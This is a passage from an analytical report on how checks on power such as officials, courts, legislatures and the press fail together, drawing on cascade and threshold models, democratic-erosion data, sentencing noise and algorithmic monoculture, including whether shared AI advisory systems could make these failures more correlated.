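*Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a review of thirty years of research by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2024), explains that cascades can stop learning completely. But the resulting agreement is fragile. In the example, it rests on the first two opinions, so one well-argued legal opinion from outside could overturn it.

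An anonymous questionnaire would distinguish the two situations. Officials who are hiding their views would call the order unlawful, while officials in a cascade would give the same answer as in public. A manager can prevent a cascade by asking all the officials for a written opinion before they hear from one another, but that doesn't help those who are afraid to sign one. Fear and cascades often occur in the same group. In the 1972 campaign press, editors apparently took agreement among rival reporters as evidence, as people do in a cascade, while the reporters were at least partly afraid of their editors.

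### Ten officials and one changed threshold

In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how much can depend on one person's willingness to act. In his model, each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must act before that person will.

Suppose ten officials privately think that an order to audit opposition donors is unlawful. The first will object even if nobody else has, the second once one other person has, the third once two have, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for nine. The first objects, so the second does too, and soon all ten have objected.

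If the second official's threshold rises from one to two, perhaps because of a new mortgage, the first official still objects, but nobody follows because everyone else is waiting for at least two objections. The number of objections falls from ten to one, even though nobody's private opinion has changed. An outsider would probably conclude that the other nine officials considered the order lawful.

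The minister can do even better by punishing the first person to object to an earlier order. If that raises everyone's threshold by one, nobody objects.

These thresholds are unusually evenly spaced. If each official's threshold is instead equally likely to be any number from 0 to 9, independently of the others, all ten object in 24% of groups and none in 35%. On average, each official objects 37% of the time. The correlation between any two officials' failures is 0.67, a little above the 0.6 in the earlier worked example. This correlation requires only that the officials watch one another, not that they share a party, a source or an adviser.

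Seeing one another object can also help officials stop an order. If they couldn't see who had objected, only those with a threshold of 0 would speak. Their failures would be independent, but each would object only 10% of the time, and all ten would still stay silent in 35% of groups. So when one objection is enough to stop the order, keeping officials apart gains nothing in this model. When six are needed, officials stop the order 31% of the time if they can see one another, but only about once in 7,000 attempts if they can't. Before the Iraq war, a few dissenters were not enough, and in cases like that the people who act as checks need to be able to encourage one another.

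### Telling people what others think

If people stay silent partly because they misjudge what others believe, correcting the mistake should change what they do. Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott tested this in *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020) with 500 young married men in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, where custom gave husbands a say over whether their wives worked. In private, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but about three-quarters of the men underestimated how many others in the room agreed.

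The researchers told a random half of the men the true figure. All the men then chose between a gift card and signing their wives up for a job-matching service. Of those told the figure, 32% chose the service, compared with 23% of the rest. Three to five months later, 16% of the wives in the informed group had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% in the other group.

So a single statistic changed behavior that mattered to these families. But these men feared their neighbors' disapproval, while an official who defies a minister may be fired or arrested even if every colleague privately agrees with the official.

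Davide Cantoni and colleagues found the opposite response in Hong Kong. For *Protests as Strategic Games* (2019), they surveyed university students before a 2016 march against the territory's government and told some of them how many other students planned to attend. Students who learned that more planned to go than they had thought became less likely to go themselves, apparently because they felt the march needed them less. Officials may reason the same way when one objection is enough to stop an order, and if each leaves it to a colleague, nobody objects.

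### Eastern Europe in 1989

Kuran's article appeared a few months before events that fit it well. In May 1989 East Germany reported that nearly 99% of voters had supported the official candidates in local elections. Officials had rigged the count, but most voters had also gone along, showing approval by folding their ballots unmarked in front of officials.

That September several thousand people marched through Leipzig on a Monday evening. On October 9 about 70,000 marched past large numbers of security forces, who did not fire. By early November the crowds had grown to hundreds of thousands, and on November 9 the government opened the Berlin Wall. Hall (2000), in *Theories of Collective Action and Revolution*, credits street protest with toppling several of the region's communist governments that autumn.

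The official institutions changed almost as quickly as the crowds grew. East German newspapers, which the party had controlled for forty years, began reporting on the comforts its leaders enjoyed. On December 1 the parliament, which had approved nearly every earlier proposal, removed the party's leading role from the constitution. Most of the editors and members of parliament were the same people as in the summer. Their sudden independence suggests that many had been hiding their views, though some were surely just pretending to agree with the new winners.

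Thresholds explain only part of the collapse. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had made clear that Soviet troops would no longer rescue the region's governments as they had in East Germany in 1953 and Hungary in 1956. This reduced the danger for everyone at once, whatever their neighbors did. Private opinion had also changed. Confidential surveys by a youth research institute in Leipzig found that young East Germans' attachment to the state fell steeply in the late 1980s.

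It is hard to measure how many people privately opposed a dictatorship before it fell, because anyone asked afterward has good reason to claim they did. Lohmann, reviewing a book on the East German revolution that relied on survey data, praised its systematic approach but had reservations about its theory and data.

Hidden opposition does not always surface when people begin to protest. In June 1989 the Chinese army killed hundreds of people, possibly many more, while clearing protesters from Beijing. The protests ended, and the Communist Party still governs. The soldiers' obedience mattered at least as much as what people privately believed.

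### The law firms

Fear can weaken courts even when judges are not afraid, because courts can rule only on the cases that people bring. Early in 2025, President Trump signed executive orders against prominent law firms with links to his opponents or to prosecutors who had investigated him. The orders sought to take away the lawyers' security clearances, restrict their access to federal buildings and cancel the firms' government contracts, according to States United's litigation summary, *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

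Paul Weiss, one of the first firms Trump targeted, made a deal within a week and promised $40 million of free legal work. Its chairman, Brad Karp, told colleagues that the firm had hoped the rest of the profession would support it, but that rivals had instead tried to take its clients and lawyers. In the model's terms, Paul Weiss was waiting for others to act and saw nobody act. Over the next few weeks, eight more firms made deals, each promising $100 million or $125 million, although Trump had issued no order against them. The nine pledges came to $940 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Rattles Top Law Firms Before Bowing Out of Court Fight*.

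Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey sued, and all four won. Howell (2025) wrote in the first final ruling, *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice*, that no president had ever issued such an order against a law firm. In the last, *Susman Godfrey LLP v. Executive Office of the President* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025), the court noted that every court to consider one of these orders had found grave constitutional violations and permanently blocked the whole order. Republican presidents had appointed two of the four judges, so the rulings did not follow party lines.

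In March 2026 the Justice Department abandoned its appeals and revived them a day later without explanation, according to the Associated Press's *After abandoning law firm executive orders, Trump administration reverses course* (2026). Three appeals judges heard the cases together on May 14 and did not say when they would rule, radio station WDBO reported. A lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders* thought the government's best hopes were a dissent from the panel's one Trump appointee or a partial victory on security clearances.

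The American Bar Association has separately sued over what it calls a policy of intimidation. On March 31, 2026, a judge let the case proceed, finding that the association had plausibly argued that the orders and deals chilled free speech (Bloomberg Government's *ABA’s Trump ‘Law Firm Intimidation’ Suit Gets Greenlight* (2026)). The government has since tried again to stop Susman Godfrey from representing the association (Law360's *DOJ Renews Bid To Oust Susman From ABA Trump EO Case*).

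These victories help to show whether the firms that settled were afraid or mistaken about the law. If they had settled because they expected the orders to survive in court, the government's four defeats should have changed their minds. Yet large firms were still mostly absent from court challenges to Trump's policies, according to reporting by the legal writer David Lat cited in *To Dodge A Fight With Trump, Law Firms Cut Deals* (Masnick, 2026). Some firms that Trump never targeted have also become more careful about the clients and cases they accept. Fear explains this better than a mistake about the law does, because a firm can win in court and still lose clients who need the government's goodwill.

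But fear did not silence the whole profession. More than 500 firms signed a brief supporting Perkins Coie in April 2025, though none of the twenty largest by revenue did. Other firms backed the four firms on appeal in the *Brief of Amici Curiae Law Firms in Support of Plaintiffs-Appellees and Affirmance* (2026).

An institution that gives way once may resist later. In December 2024, ABC paid $15 million to settle Trump's defamation suit. Reason's *ABC's victory is the latest in a long line of judicial rebukes* (2026) counted a later court victory by the network among many rulings against Trump's attacks on free speech.

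### Can an AI model hold dissent in reserve?

Critics of AI can argue that replacing officials with AI could make it harder for checks to recover. When people agree out of fear, they keep their real opinions. If the minister in the tax case falls from power, ten officials who always thought the audit order unlawful can say so the next morning. Kuran told the political writer Yascha Mounk that people dislike falsifying their preferences and are worse off for doing it, which gives them a motive to stop as soon as they safely can. If a ministry had replaced those officials with an AI model that wrongly classed such orders as lawful, nobody in the office would have a hidden objection to reveal once the minister fell. The checks could then fail together as they do now, but without the hidden opposition that has sometimes let them recover together.

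But people still hold nearly all the offices that can stop an abuse of power, and a judge who consults a chatbot can still privately disagree with it. The critics' argument applies to a chatbot's advice only if the chatbot shapes what the judge believes. The judge would then agree sincerely, as people do in a cascade, and would not object even if it were completely safe to do so.

Sincere mistakes can be easier to correct than fear, though. A judge who relied on a wrong summary may reconsider after reading the original document, but the largest law firms did not return to the fight even after four court victories.

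A ministry can also replace a model, or run last year's decisions through a different one and see where the answers change. It can't do that with officials who have retired. But a government that likes the model's answers won't ask for the comparison. Journalists, an opposition party or a new government could ask instead, if they have access to the records and enough independent knowledge to recognize a mistake.

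Hidden dissent is also a less dependable reserve than 1989 suggests. East Germans waited forty years for their regime to fall, and North Koreans have been waiting since the 1940s. Private dissent can fade over that time. Kuran argued in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) that when people stop expressing an opinion in public, others lose the arguments for it, and a later generation may have no dissent to hide because the opinion never occurs to them.

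The argument is therefore most serious where AI replaces people who could refuse, such as the soldiers and tax officials in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Replacing only some of them can silence the rest. In the original example of ten officials with thresholds from 0 to 9, suppose a model that never objects replaces the two boldest. The other eight still think the order is unlawful, but each waits for at least two objections, and none comes. A model that reliably flagged unlawful orders could have the opposite effect if the officials treated its warning as the first objection.

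## Do courts, legislatures and media lose independence together when democracies erode?

East Germany's newspapers and parliament became independent within weeks. Democracies usually lose their checks more slowly, and political scientists have studied enough of these declines to compare when courts, legislatures and the media weakened. The checks tend to weaken in the same period, but often one after another, so one that still works can respond when another fails.

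Most of this research relies on Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden that scores 179 countries every year.

### Scoring a court or a legislature

V-Dem asks researchers and other specialists on a country to judge how its institutions behave, because nobody can count the abuses that a legislature overlooked. Typically, five or more specialists answer each question. They judge, for example, how likely the legislature would be to investigate an illegal act by the executive and issue an unfavorable report. They also judge how often the highest court, in cases that matter to the government, follows the government's wishes regardless of the judges' own view of the law. Other questions cover whether the government obeys rulings it dislikes, censors the media or harasses journalists. V-Dem combines the answers into indices that run from 0 to 1, including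 one each for legislative constraints, judicial constraints and freedom of expression.

The question about legislatures comes close to measuring a failure rate. The judicial index is harder to interpret because it mixes what judges do with how the government responds. If a court annuls the minister's audit order and the minister ignores the ruling, the index falls even though the judges did their job.

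### Which checks weaken first

*Institutional Order in Episodes of Autocratization* (Sato, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2022) examines all 69 completed episodes between 1900 and 2021 in which a democracy declined substantially. It uses 31 V-Dem indicators: 7 of horizontal accountability (courts, legislatures and oversight bodies), 13 of diagonal accountability (the media and civil society) and 11 of vertical accountability (elections and parties).

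The researchers compared the indicators two at a time. If a country's score for multiparty elections was higher than its score for legislative investigations at most points during these episodes, they inferred that investigations declined first. They repeated this for every pair to get a general order. Horizontal accountability usually declined first, then diagonal, then vertical. They had expected the media and civil society to decline first, based on the political scientist Juan Linz's classic account of how democracies break down. A later version, *How Autocratization Unfolds* (2025), covers 63 episodes up to 2022 and finds the same order.

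The order in which institutions weaken varies. In countries with long experience of democracy, the media and civil society weakened earlier, perhaps because leaders chose easier targets than well-established courts. Since 1994, elected leaders have done most of the damage, and courts and legislatures have weakened earlier than they used to. On average, censorship and harassment of journalists worsen early, close to when legislative oversight is lost, so legislatures and the press may often weaken at nearly the same time.

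The method has two weaknesses. An indicator that starts low can look like an early decliner even if it never changes, so the result depends on whether a given score means the same thing for elections as for oversight. V-Dem also re-rates the quality of elections only in election years. If a government ruined the electoral system in its first year, the scores might not reflect it until the next vote. This delay may partly explain why vertical accountability seems to decline last.

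Sato and colleagues studied the order of the declines but deliberately ignored the time between them, because the same process can run quickly in one country and slowly in another. Democracy broke down in 62 of the 69 episodes, so whatever time the later checks had was usually too short to save it.

### The position at the end of 2025

*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 44 countries, home to 41% of the world's population, that were becoming less democratic at the end of 2025, and only 18 that were becoming more democratic. But V-Dem's steering committee notes that most countries were about as democratic in 2025 as in 2015. Both can be true, since some of the countries becoming less democratic are very large.

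The 44 countries had not all lost the same checks. Since their declines began, censorship had become substantially worse in 32 of them, and legislatures had become substantially less willing to investigate in 20. High court independence had fallen substantially in at most 18. These counts don't fit the idea that every check falls whenever one does, although some of the 44 were already autocracies whose checks had little room to weaken further.

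The United States had the largest decline of any country in 2025. Its score for liberal democracy, which covers elections and checks on the executive, fell from 0.75 to 0.57 (likely range 0.51 to 0.62). This was the country's largest one-year fall in V-Dem's data, which go back to 1789. Legislative constraints fell from 0.86 to 0.61, while judicial constraints fell only from 0.90 to 0.84. Freedom of expression fell from 0.94 in 2023 to 0.73 in 2025. According to Nord and colleagues, an overall decline of this size took more than four years under Viktor Orbán in Hungary and about a decade under Narendra Modi in India.

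One party controlled the presidency and both chambers of Congress that year, which helps explain why the legislature's score fell so much further than the courts'. Voters then gave both chambers to the other party in November 2026, so in this case they had time to respond after the legislature had failed as a check.

### From an order to a correlation

The order of decline that Sato and colleagues found does not show how strongly the declines are correlated. Anyone can calculate a correlation from V-Dem's public data, but the result depends heavily on the method. Comparing countries' scores in a single year would give a high correlation because Denmark scores well on almost everything and North Korea scores badly, but this reveals little about erosion. It is better to correlate the yearly changes in each country's indices.

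Even then, a gap between declines can hide the connection. Suppose a country's legislative score falls by 0.2 in the first year of a decade, its media score falls by 0.2 in the second, and neither changes again. The correlation between changes in the same year is −0.11, but the correlation between each change in the legislative score and the media score's change a year later is 1. Researchers would therefore need to try several delays. They should also separate coups from erosion by elected leaders, because a few coups that closed every institution at once could dominate the result.

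A correlation between yearly scores also differs from ρ, the correlation between failures on particular occasions, but we can work out roughly how one leads to the other. Suppose that over twenty years a court and a newspaper are each weak for ten. Each fails to stop 55% of abuses in its weak years and 5% in its other years, and nothing else links them. If they are weak in the same ten years, ρ is 0.30. But even a short gap can preserve a good deal of independence. If the newspaper weakens and recovers two years after the court, they share only eight weak years and ρ falls to 0.18.

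### Why checks weaken in the same years

The simplest explanation for courts, legislatures and media losing independence together is that one government attacks all of them. Nord and colleagues describe how Prime Minister Robert Fico's government in Slovakia closed the Special Prosecutor's Office in 2024 and effectively took control of the judiciary and the public broadcasters. Party loyalty makes such attacks easier when the governing party also controls the legislature.

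The failure of one check on power can also make the next failure possible. In El Salvador, a legislature controlled by President Nayib Bukele's party disabled the highest court as a check by replacing its judges. This weakened the limits on how long a president can stay in power. Bukele then won a second term in 2024 despite a constitutional ban on immediate re-election, and in 2025 the legislature abolished presidential term limits.

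El Salvador fits both explanations, since Bukele's party wanted each of these changes. If failures spread from one check to the next, defending the legislature also protects the court, but if a determined government attacks each check separately, defending one may only delay the damage to the others. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could look for cases in which one check weakened for reasons unrelated to the government's plans, and see whether the others followed. Peru suggests that erosion doesn't require a single determined leader. It had seven presidents between 2020 and early 2026, and some scholars blame its legislature for the decline.

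The correlation could also come partly from the experts who rate each country. V-Dem asks specialists in elections and parties to answer the questions on those subjects, so different people may rate the courts. But the experts probably follow much of the same news. If a shocking event makes them all gloomier about a country, they may lower their ratings of its courts, legislature and press together when only one of those institutions has changed, and using several raters wouldn't remove this shared error.

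Researchers disagree about how serious democratic erosion is. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng (2023) compared expert ratings with more objective indicators, such as how well governments do in elections, and found different trends. They considered that experts may be biased, or that leaders may be undermining democracy in subtle ways that the objective indicators miss. In *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion*, Helmke and Rau found no signs of such bias in 19 waves of surveys about American democracy, though they could not test Little and Meng's hypothesis directly.

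In the American scores for 2025, the legislative score fell about four times as far as the judicial one, which also suggests that experts didn't simply mark everything down. Pew Research Center notes that three organizations' ratings all show American democracy weakening, with notable declines in 2025. Their agreement is evidence that the decline is real, but it would be stronger evidence if their experts had no news sources in common.

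### Would a stronger court have prevented it?

If courts and legislatures protect democracy, erosion should begin less often where they are strong. To test this, van Lit (2026), in *Autocratic Counterfactuals*, collected 50 episodes since 1990 in which elected leaders began to erode a democracy. For each, van Lit looked for a democracy in the same region that did not erode but had nearly the same institutions over a two-year period, except for one that was allowed to differ. For example, Hungary in 2004 and 2005 closely resembled Albania in 2013 and 2014 on several measures of legislative oversight. Comparing the two helps show whether a greater readiness to investigate the executive makes erosion less likely. Van Lit did this for 21 features of politics.

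Neither judicial nor legislative constraints had a statistically significant effect. Only lower ideological polarization, meaning fewer major clashes of opinion over political issues, was consistently associated with less erosion. In the simplest version of the analysis, reducing polarization by a tenth of the scale cut the odds of erosion by about 80%, but the data are compatible with a reduction of anywhere from about 20% to 96%. The polarization finding is suggestive at best, because this range is wide and because testing 21 features at the usual 5% threshold produces about one positive result by chance even if none matters.

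Courts and legislatures may still have an effect that the study didn't detect, as van Lit points out, because the samples were small. No comparison had more than 48 matched episodes, and many of the matches were imperfect. The design could also miss the benefit of checks that work only in combination. It tests whether one stronger institution helps when similar institutions stay the same, but a court willing to rule against the government may achieve little if the legislature won't back it and newspapers don't report its rulings.

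### Where erosion stopped

Laebens and Lührmann (2021), in *What halts democratic erosion?*, studied three countries where democracy eroded without breaking down: Benin from 2007 to 2012, Ecuador from 2008 to 2010 and South Korea from 2008 to 2016. They found that erosion stopped when protesters or the media put pressure on the government at the same time as courts, legislators, voters or rival politicians did. Term limits, independent courts, economic trouble and public anger about corruption helped.

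In South Korea, the influence of checks on one another, which can make them fail together, helped them succeed together. In 2016 journalists revealed that a friend of President Park Geun-hye had been influencing state business without holding public office. Huge crowds demanded that Park resign, and the president's approval rating fell to 5%. In December the legislature voted to impeach Park, with support from members of the president's own party, and the Constitutional Court removed Park from office the following March. The protests had made it safer for Park's allies to defect, much as each objection in Granovetter's model makes the next one easier.

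Laebens and Lührmann chose these countries because erosion had stopped there, so the cases can't show how often simultaneous pressure fails. Not all the recoveries lasted. Benin's voters elected a new president, Patrice Talon, in 2016, and its democracy had broken down by 2019. Nord and colleagues now list Ecuador among the countries at risk of a new decline.

South Korea faced a much faster threat in December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the legislature. Lawmakers got into the building and voted to end martial law within hours. They later impeached Yoon, and the Constitutional Court removed him in April 2025. Lawmakers were able to respond so quickly because they could recognize the danger immediately and had the legal power to stop it.

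### Could shared AI systems shorten the gaps?

Institutions fail at different times partly because a government has to take them over one by one. It may have to wait for judges to retire, find a friendly buyer for a television station and replace the officials who run elections. If courts, legislatures and newsrooms all relied on the same AI system to judge whether official acts were lawful, one error or deliberate change might weaken them all at once. Each would then be less likely to notice that the others had failed.

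This is a hypothesis, because the studies of erosion described here do not measure the use of AI, and V-Dem's yearly scores are too coarse to show gaps of a few weeks. A simple calculation shows why such gaps would matter. Suppose a country votes every four years and erosion begins at a random point between elections. Voters always get a fair chance to remove the government if elections stay fair for four years after the first check weakens, but only one time in four if they stay fair for one year. In the one-year case, a government that began eroding checks just after winning an election would never face a fair vote.

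AI may not have such a large effect. The American decline in 2025 was already very fast, and V-Dem's report attributes it mainly to a president who concentrated power and a Congress that allowed it. Much of what V-Dem measures, such as ignoring court rulings and harassing reporters, doesn't depend on the advice institutions receive. AI could also give later checks more time to respond. For example, a newspaper that used it to search court records might notice sooner that judges had stopped ruling against the government.

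To test the hypothesis, researchers would need to know when each institution first failed to respond to an abuse and which AI systems it was using. They could then check whether failures came closer together in time among institutions that shared a system than among those that did not.

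## Does inconsistency among human officials protect against simultaneous failure?

Officials sometimes fail on different occasions because they disagree. Two judges can read the same file and reach different decisions, and one judge may decide the same case differently on different days. *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) treats this unwanted variation, or decision noise, as a serious flaw in human judgment. It could also be an accidental safeguard, because an unlawful order that gets past most officials may still reach one who happens to object. This would be much less likely if they all followed one AI model.

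Bias is the average error, and noise is the spread of judgments around their average. Suppose the right sentence for a crime is five years, and four judges choose three, five, seven and nine. Their average is six, so their bias is one year too harsh. The average squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance of the sentences, or 1 + 5 = 6. Without the noise, all four judges would give six years, which is one year too long.

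Kahneman and colleagues distinguish three kinds of noise, according to Econlib's review. Level noise arises because some judges are harsher overall than others, pattern noise because judges react differently to particular kinds of case, and occasion noise because the same judge varies from day to day.

### How much officials disagree

For *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study*, Partridge and Eldridge (1974) collected sentences from 50 federal judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont for the same 20 case files, which came from real cases with names and other details changed. In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed about whether to send the defendant to prison. The widest range of sentences for one defendant was from 3 years in prison to 20. Parole would have narrowed some of these gaps. That defendant could have applied for release after anywhere from one year to six years and eight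 months, depending on the sentence.

Almost all of the judges were relatively severe in some cases and relatively mild in others, so differences in their average severity (level noise) accounted for less than half of the noise.

Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues (1981), in *Sentence Decisionmaking*, analyzed a national survey in which 208 federal judges chose sentences for 16 invented cases of robbery and fraud. The prison terms averaged seven years. Differences between the cases accounted for 45% of the variation in prison terms, and differences in the judges' general harshness for 21%. The remaining 34% came mostly from judges reacting differently to particular features of a case, such as whether the crime was robbery or fraud. The judges had only seven facts about each case, and they might have agreed more if they had known more.

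Judges' real sentences vary too. The Transactional Records Access Clearinghouse (TRAC), a data project at Syracuse University, analyzed more than 370,000 federal cases from 2007 to 2011 and reported in *Surprising Judge-to-Judge Variations* that judges in the same district could typically give very different sentences for similar crimes. A later analysis, *The Impact of the Identity of the Judge on Sentencing* (2021), found wide differences in some courthouses and wide agreement in others, so if inconsistency is a safeguard, some courthouses have much less of it than others.

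The gaps are even more striking in asylum cases, where a judge decides whether someone can stay in the United States or must return to a country where they fear persecution. Immigration judges granted asylum to 54% of applicants in San Francisco and 12% in Atlanta between January 2000 and August 2004, according to Reason's *Oh, to Be Chinese in Orlando*. The national average was 40%. Part of the gap between the two cities may arise because their applicants come from different countries.

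Comparing how judges in the same court treat applicants from the same country largely removes that problem. Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, in *Refugee Roulette* (2007), found that one Miami judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants while another in the same building granted it to 88%. They argue that the most important moment in many cases is when a clerk randomly assigns the application to an official. The judge's gender and earlier career also strongly affected the outcome.

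### When one refusal is enough

Suppose the minister in the tax case has to send the unlawful order to twenty regional tax offices, and the official in each has only a one in ten chance of refusing. If the officials decide independently, at least one of them refuses 88% of the time. If all twenty follow an AI model that rejects one such order in ten, someone refuses only 10% of the time, even though each official is just as likely to refuse as before.

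One refusal may only protect the donors in one region, though, unless that official can block the whole plan or alert someone who can.

Noise can also help the minister if the plan needs only one willing official. Suppose each official would obey the order only one time in ten. A minister who can ask twenty of them in turn still has an 88% chance of finding one who obeys. In October 1973, President Nixon ordered the attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general refused and resigned, the deputy refused too, and the next official in line, Robert Bork, carried out the order. The refusals still mattered, because the public outcry helped force Nixon to accept a new prosecutor.

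So noise protects people best when an abuse needs many officials to cooperate, or when the government can't choose who decides. Random assignment, as in the asylum courts, makes choosing harder. But a government can still learn which judges are generally strict with it and avoid or replace them. American immigration judges, for example, work for the Justice Department, which is part of the executive. Pattern noise is harder to exploit because the same judge may be lenient in one case and strict in the next.

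These studies measure disagreement about ordinary cases, not how officials respond to an abusive order. Officials can disagree widely about details without any of them refusing to comply. In the case where sentences ranged from 3 to 20 years, every judge chose prison, so their disagreement would not have protected a defendant who should have stayed free.

### The costs of noise

Officials who refuse unpredictably also refuse people who are in the right. A refugee whom a strict judge wrongly rejects may be in danger after returning home, and isn't helped when a lenient judge wrongly accepts someone else. Errors in opposite directions cancel only when someone combines the decisions, as when several judges hear a case together. In the earlier example, the four judges' average sentence was only a year too long, but one defendant still got nine years instead of five.

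Inconsistency among officials also obstructs lawful government. If each of the twenty tax officials independently refused 2% of lawful instructions, about a third of lawful policies would be refused by at least one of them.

Noise also cannot correct a bias that all officials share. American intelligence agencies disagreed about Iraq's aluminum tubes, but nearly all accepted that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. Hedden and Raghavan, who defend monoculture, point out that hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents. A candidate with a foreign accent can apply to many firms and meet the same prejudice at each.

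Reducing noise does not require making officials depend on one source. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues recommended better training and more independent appeals rather than quotas for asylum decisions. Washington University in St. Louis' *Repairing the U.S. asylum system* describes a reply in which the immigration law scholar Stephen Legomsky warned against drastic remedies and thought some inconsistency was tolerable. The disparities have lasted, and the Minnesota Star Tribune's *For immigrants seeking asylum in Minnesota, success depends partly on which judge* (2024) describes them in one state seventeen years after the study.

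### How a better algorithm can produce worse choices

A shared algorithm can make a group's decisions worse even if it is more accurate than each decision-maker. In a simple hiring example, two firms each want to hire one person, and one candidate is far better than the rest. Each firm's recruiters recognize the best candidate half the time, independently of the other firm's. The firms choose in random order, and a firm that misses the best candidate hires someone ordinary.

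A vendor now offers both firms an algorithm that identifies the star 70% of the time. It gives both firms the same ranking, so if it misses the star for one, it misses the star for the other. The table shows one firm's chance of hiring the star.

| | Rival uses its recruiters | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiters | 37.5% | 32.5% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 52.5% | 35% |

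Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever its rival does. But when both adopt it, each firm's chance of hiring the star falls from 37.5% to 35%, and the chance that either firm does falls from 75% to 70%. Their combined result would be best if only one switched, since one of them would then hire the star 85% of the time.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved a general version of this result under two conditions. When two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second. The firm that chooses second must also do better when its rival uses a less accurate ranking. Under these conditions, for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms would rationally adopt, even though they would hire better people if neither did.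 This harm could be hard to notice because it doesn't require a breakdown or unusual event.

The loss can be small. In one of their examples with three candidates, the firms hired people worth about 4% less than if both had used human evaluators. In another, with three firms and four candidates, the average value of a hire fell only from 0.552 to 0.551. Sharing an algorithm makes no difference under one standard model of how people rank things. They also found a case with 15 candidates in which a firm did better by using its rival's ranking than by using an equally accurate independent one.

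### Hedden and Raghavan's reply

Raghavan and the philosopher Brian Hedden later examined the wider case against monoculture and rejected the best-known objection, that one algorithm would shut the same people out everywhere. If every firm uses the same ranking, the first firm hires the top candidate and the second hires the runner-up, so a candidate rejected by one firm may get a job at the next.

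With three candidates and two jobs, a single ranking used for both jobs can take six forms, and a given candidate comes last in two of them. If each job has its own ranking, the two rankings can take 36 forms together, and that candidate ends up without a job in 12. The chance of getting no job is one in three either way, as long as nothing is known about the algorithms.

Separate algorithms may not protect a minority group, even though it is unlikely that all of them are biased against it, because people can miss out without coming last in any ranking. If every algorithm ranks someone second, and each firm's first choice is different, that person gets no job. Hedden and Raghavan conclude that a shared algorithm could make the exclusion of a whole group more or less likely, depending on the available algorithms' biases. A single algorithm may also make discrimination easier to find, because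 there is only one ranking to inspect.

Another version of the objection is that the same people would be out of work year after year. One reply is that this can happen with separate algorithms too. Suppose one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. The firms hire A and C. If both rankings reverse the following year, the firms hire A and C again, and B is still unemployed.

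In simulations of hiring, 1,000 candidates applied for jobs, and firms estimated each candidate's quality with some random error. Firms that all shared one estimate hired weaker candidates than firms that each made their own. A combined system that averaged all the firms' separate estimates did best, because it used every estimate in every decision, while firms deciding separately each used only their own.

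A shared system can also stop people from learning. If a good option does badly at first by chance, people who always choose what looks best will abandon it and may never discover their mistake. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, society is more likely to end up with the evidence to identify the better of two options if separate groups don't share results than if one group shares everything. In hiring, firms can't all hire the same person, so they have to try some lower-ranked candidates. In simulations of this case, separate algorithms still did better than an ordinary shared one, but a combined system again chose better candidates than either.

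They add that such a system may be impractical, because combining every hiring manager's judgment would mean asking every manager, which defeats the purpose of an algorithm. They also argue that competition limits the damage, because a firm can profit by finding good people whom its rivals' algorithm overlooks.

### From jobs to unlawful orders

Hedden and Raghavan leave criminal justice to later work, but they contrast hiring with film awards. In their example, every jury could give its prize to the same actor, so a shared ranking would leave more actors without a prize. Checks on power resemble these juries because all of them can approve the same unlawful order.

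The information objection does carry over to checks, and it is stronger there because one correct refusal may be enough. The argument about learning also carries over. If a shared model gives low priority to a certain kind of complaint, no office investigates it, and nobody collects the evidence that would show the model was wrong.

Averaging works well in hiring, but it can hide a lone objection. Suppose the combined system averages five models, and only one of them correctly classes an order as unlawful. The average comes out as lawful, but if five separate offices had each used one of the models, one office would have objected. Before the combined system could replace separate checks, it would have to report every objection, including the false alarms. Officials would still have to act on its warnings, and whoever controlled the system could turn off all five models at once.

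Competition also protects checks less than it protects firms. In the hiring example, suppose the algorithm spotted the star only 60% of the time. A firm whose rival used it would do better with its own recruiters, who might find a star that the algorithm had missed. A newspaper has a similar reason to look where its rivals don't, because it wants exclusive stories. But a court or tax office that cares only about its own error rate would adopt any tool more accurate than its staff, even if every other check already used it.

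### Consistent models and 123 retired judges

Models may already be more consistent than judges. A University of Haifa study, *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges' and were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were.

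The study acknowledges that nobody knows the correct sentence, and uses the judges' average as a minimal standard. It argues that models which beat the judges by this standard are closer to any plausible correct answer. But a model can be closer to the average than the judges typically are and still be further from the correct sentence. Suppose four judges choose 4, 6, 8 and 10 years, and the correct sentence is 10. Their average is 7, and they are 2 years away from it on average. A model that chooses 6 years is only 1 year from that average, but it is 4 years from the correct sentence, while the judges are 3 years from it on average.

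The average contains any bias the judges share, so a model that copied the bias perfectly would get a perfect score. The test also rewards a model for not being an outlier, even when the outlier is the only judge who got it right, and that judge may be the one who matters for checks on power.

Consistent decisions can still be biased. NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors* tested models as jurors in sexual assault cases. The models varied less than human jurors and were less likely to convict, but showed the same psychological biases. *Is Artificial Intelligence Fair for All?* examined 3,236 sentencing recommendations from six models, which on average gave heterosexual defendants longer sentences than LGBTQ defendants. Telling the models about general legal principles reduced the gap but did not remove it. A court that replaced inconsistent judges with such a model would treat similar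 defendants within each group more alike, but it would apply the same bias to every case.

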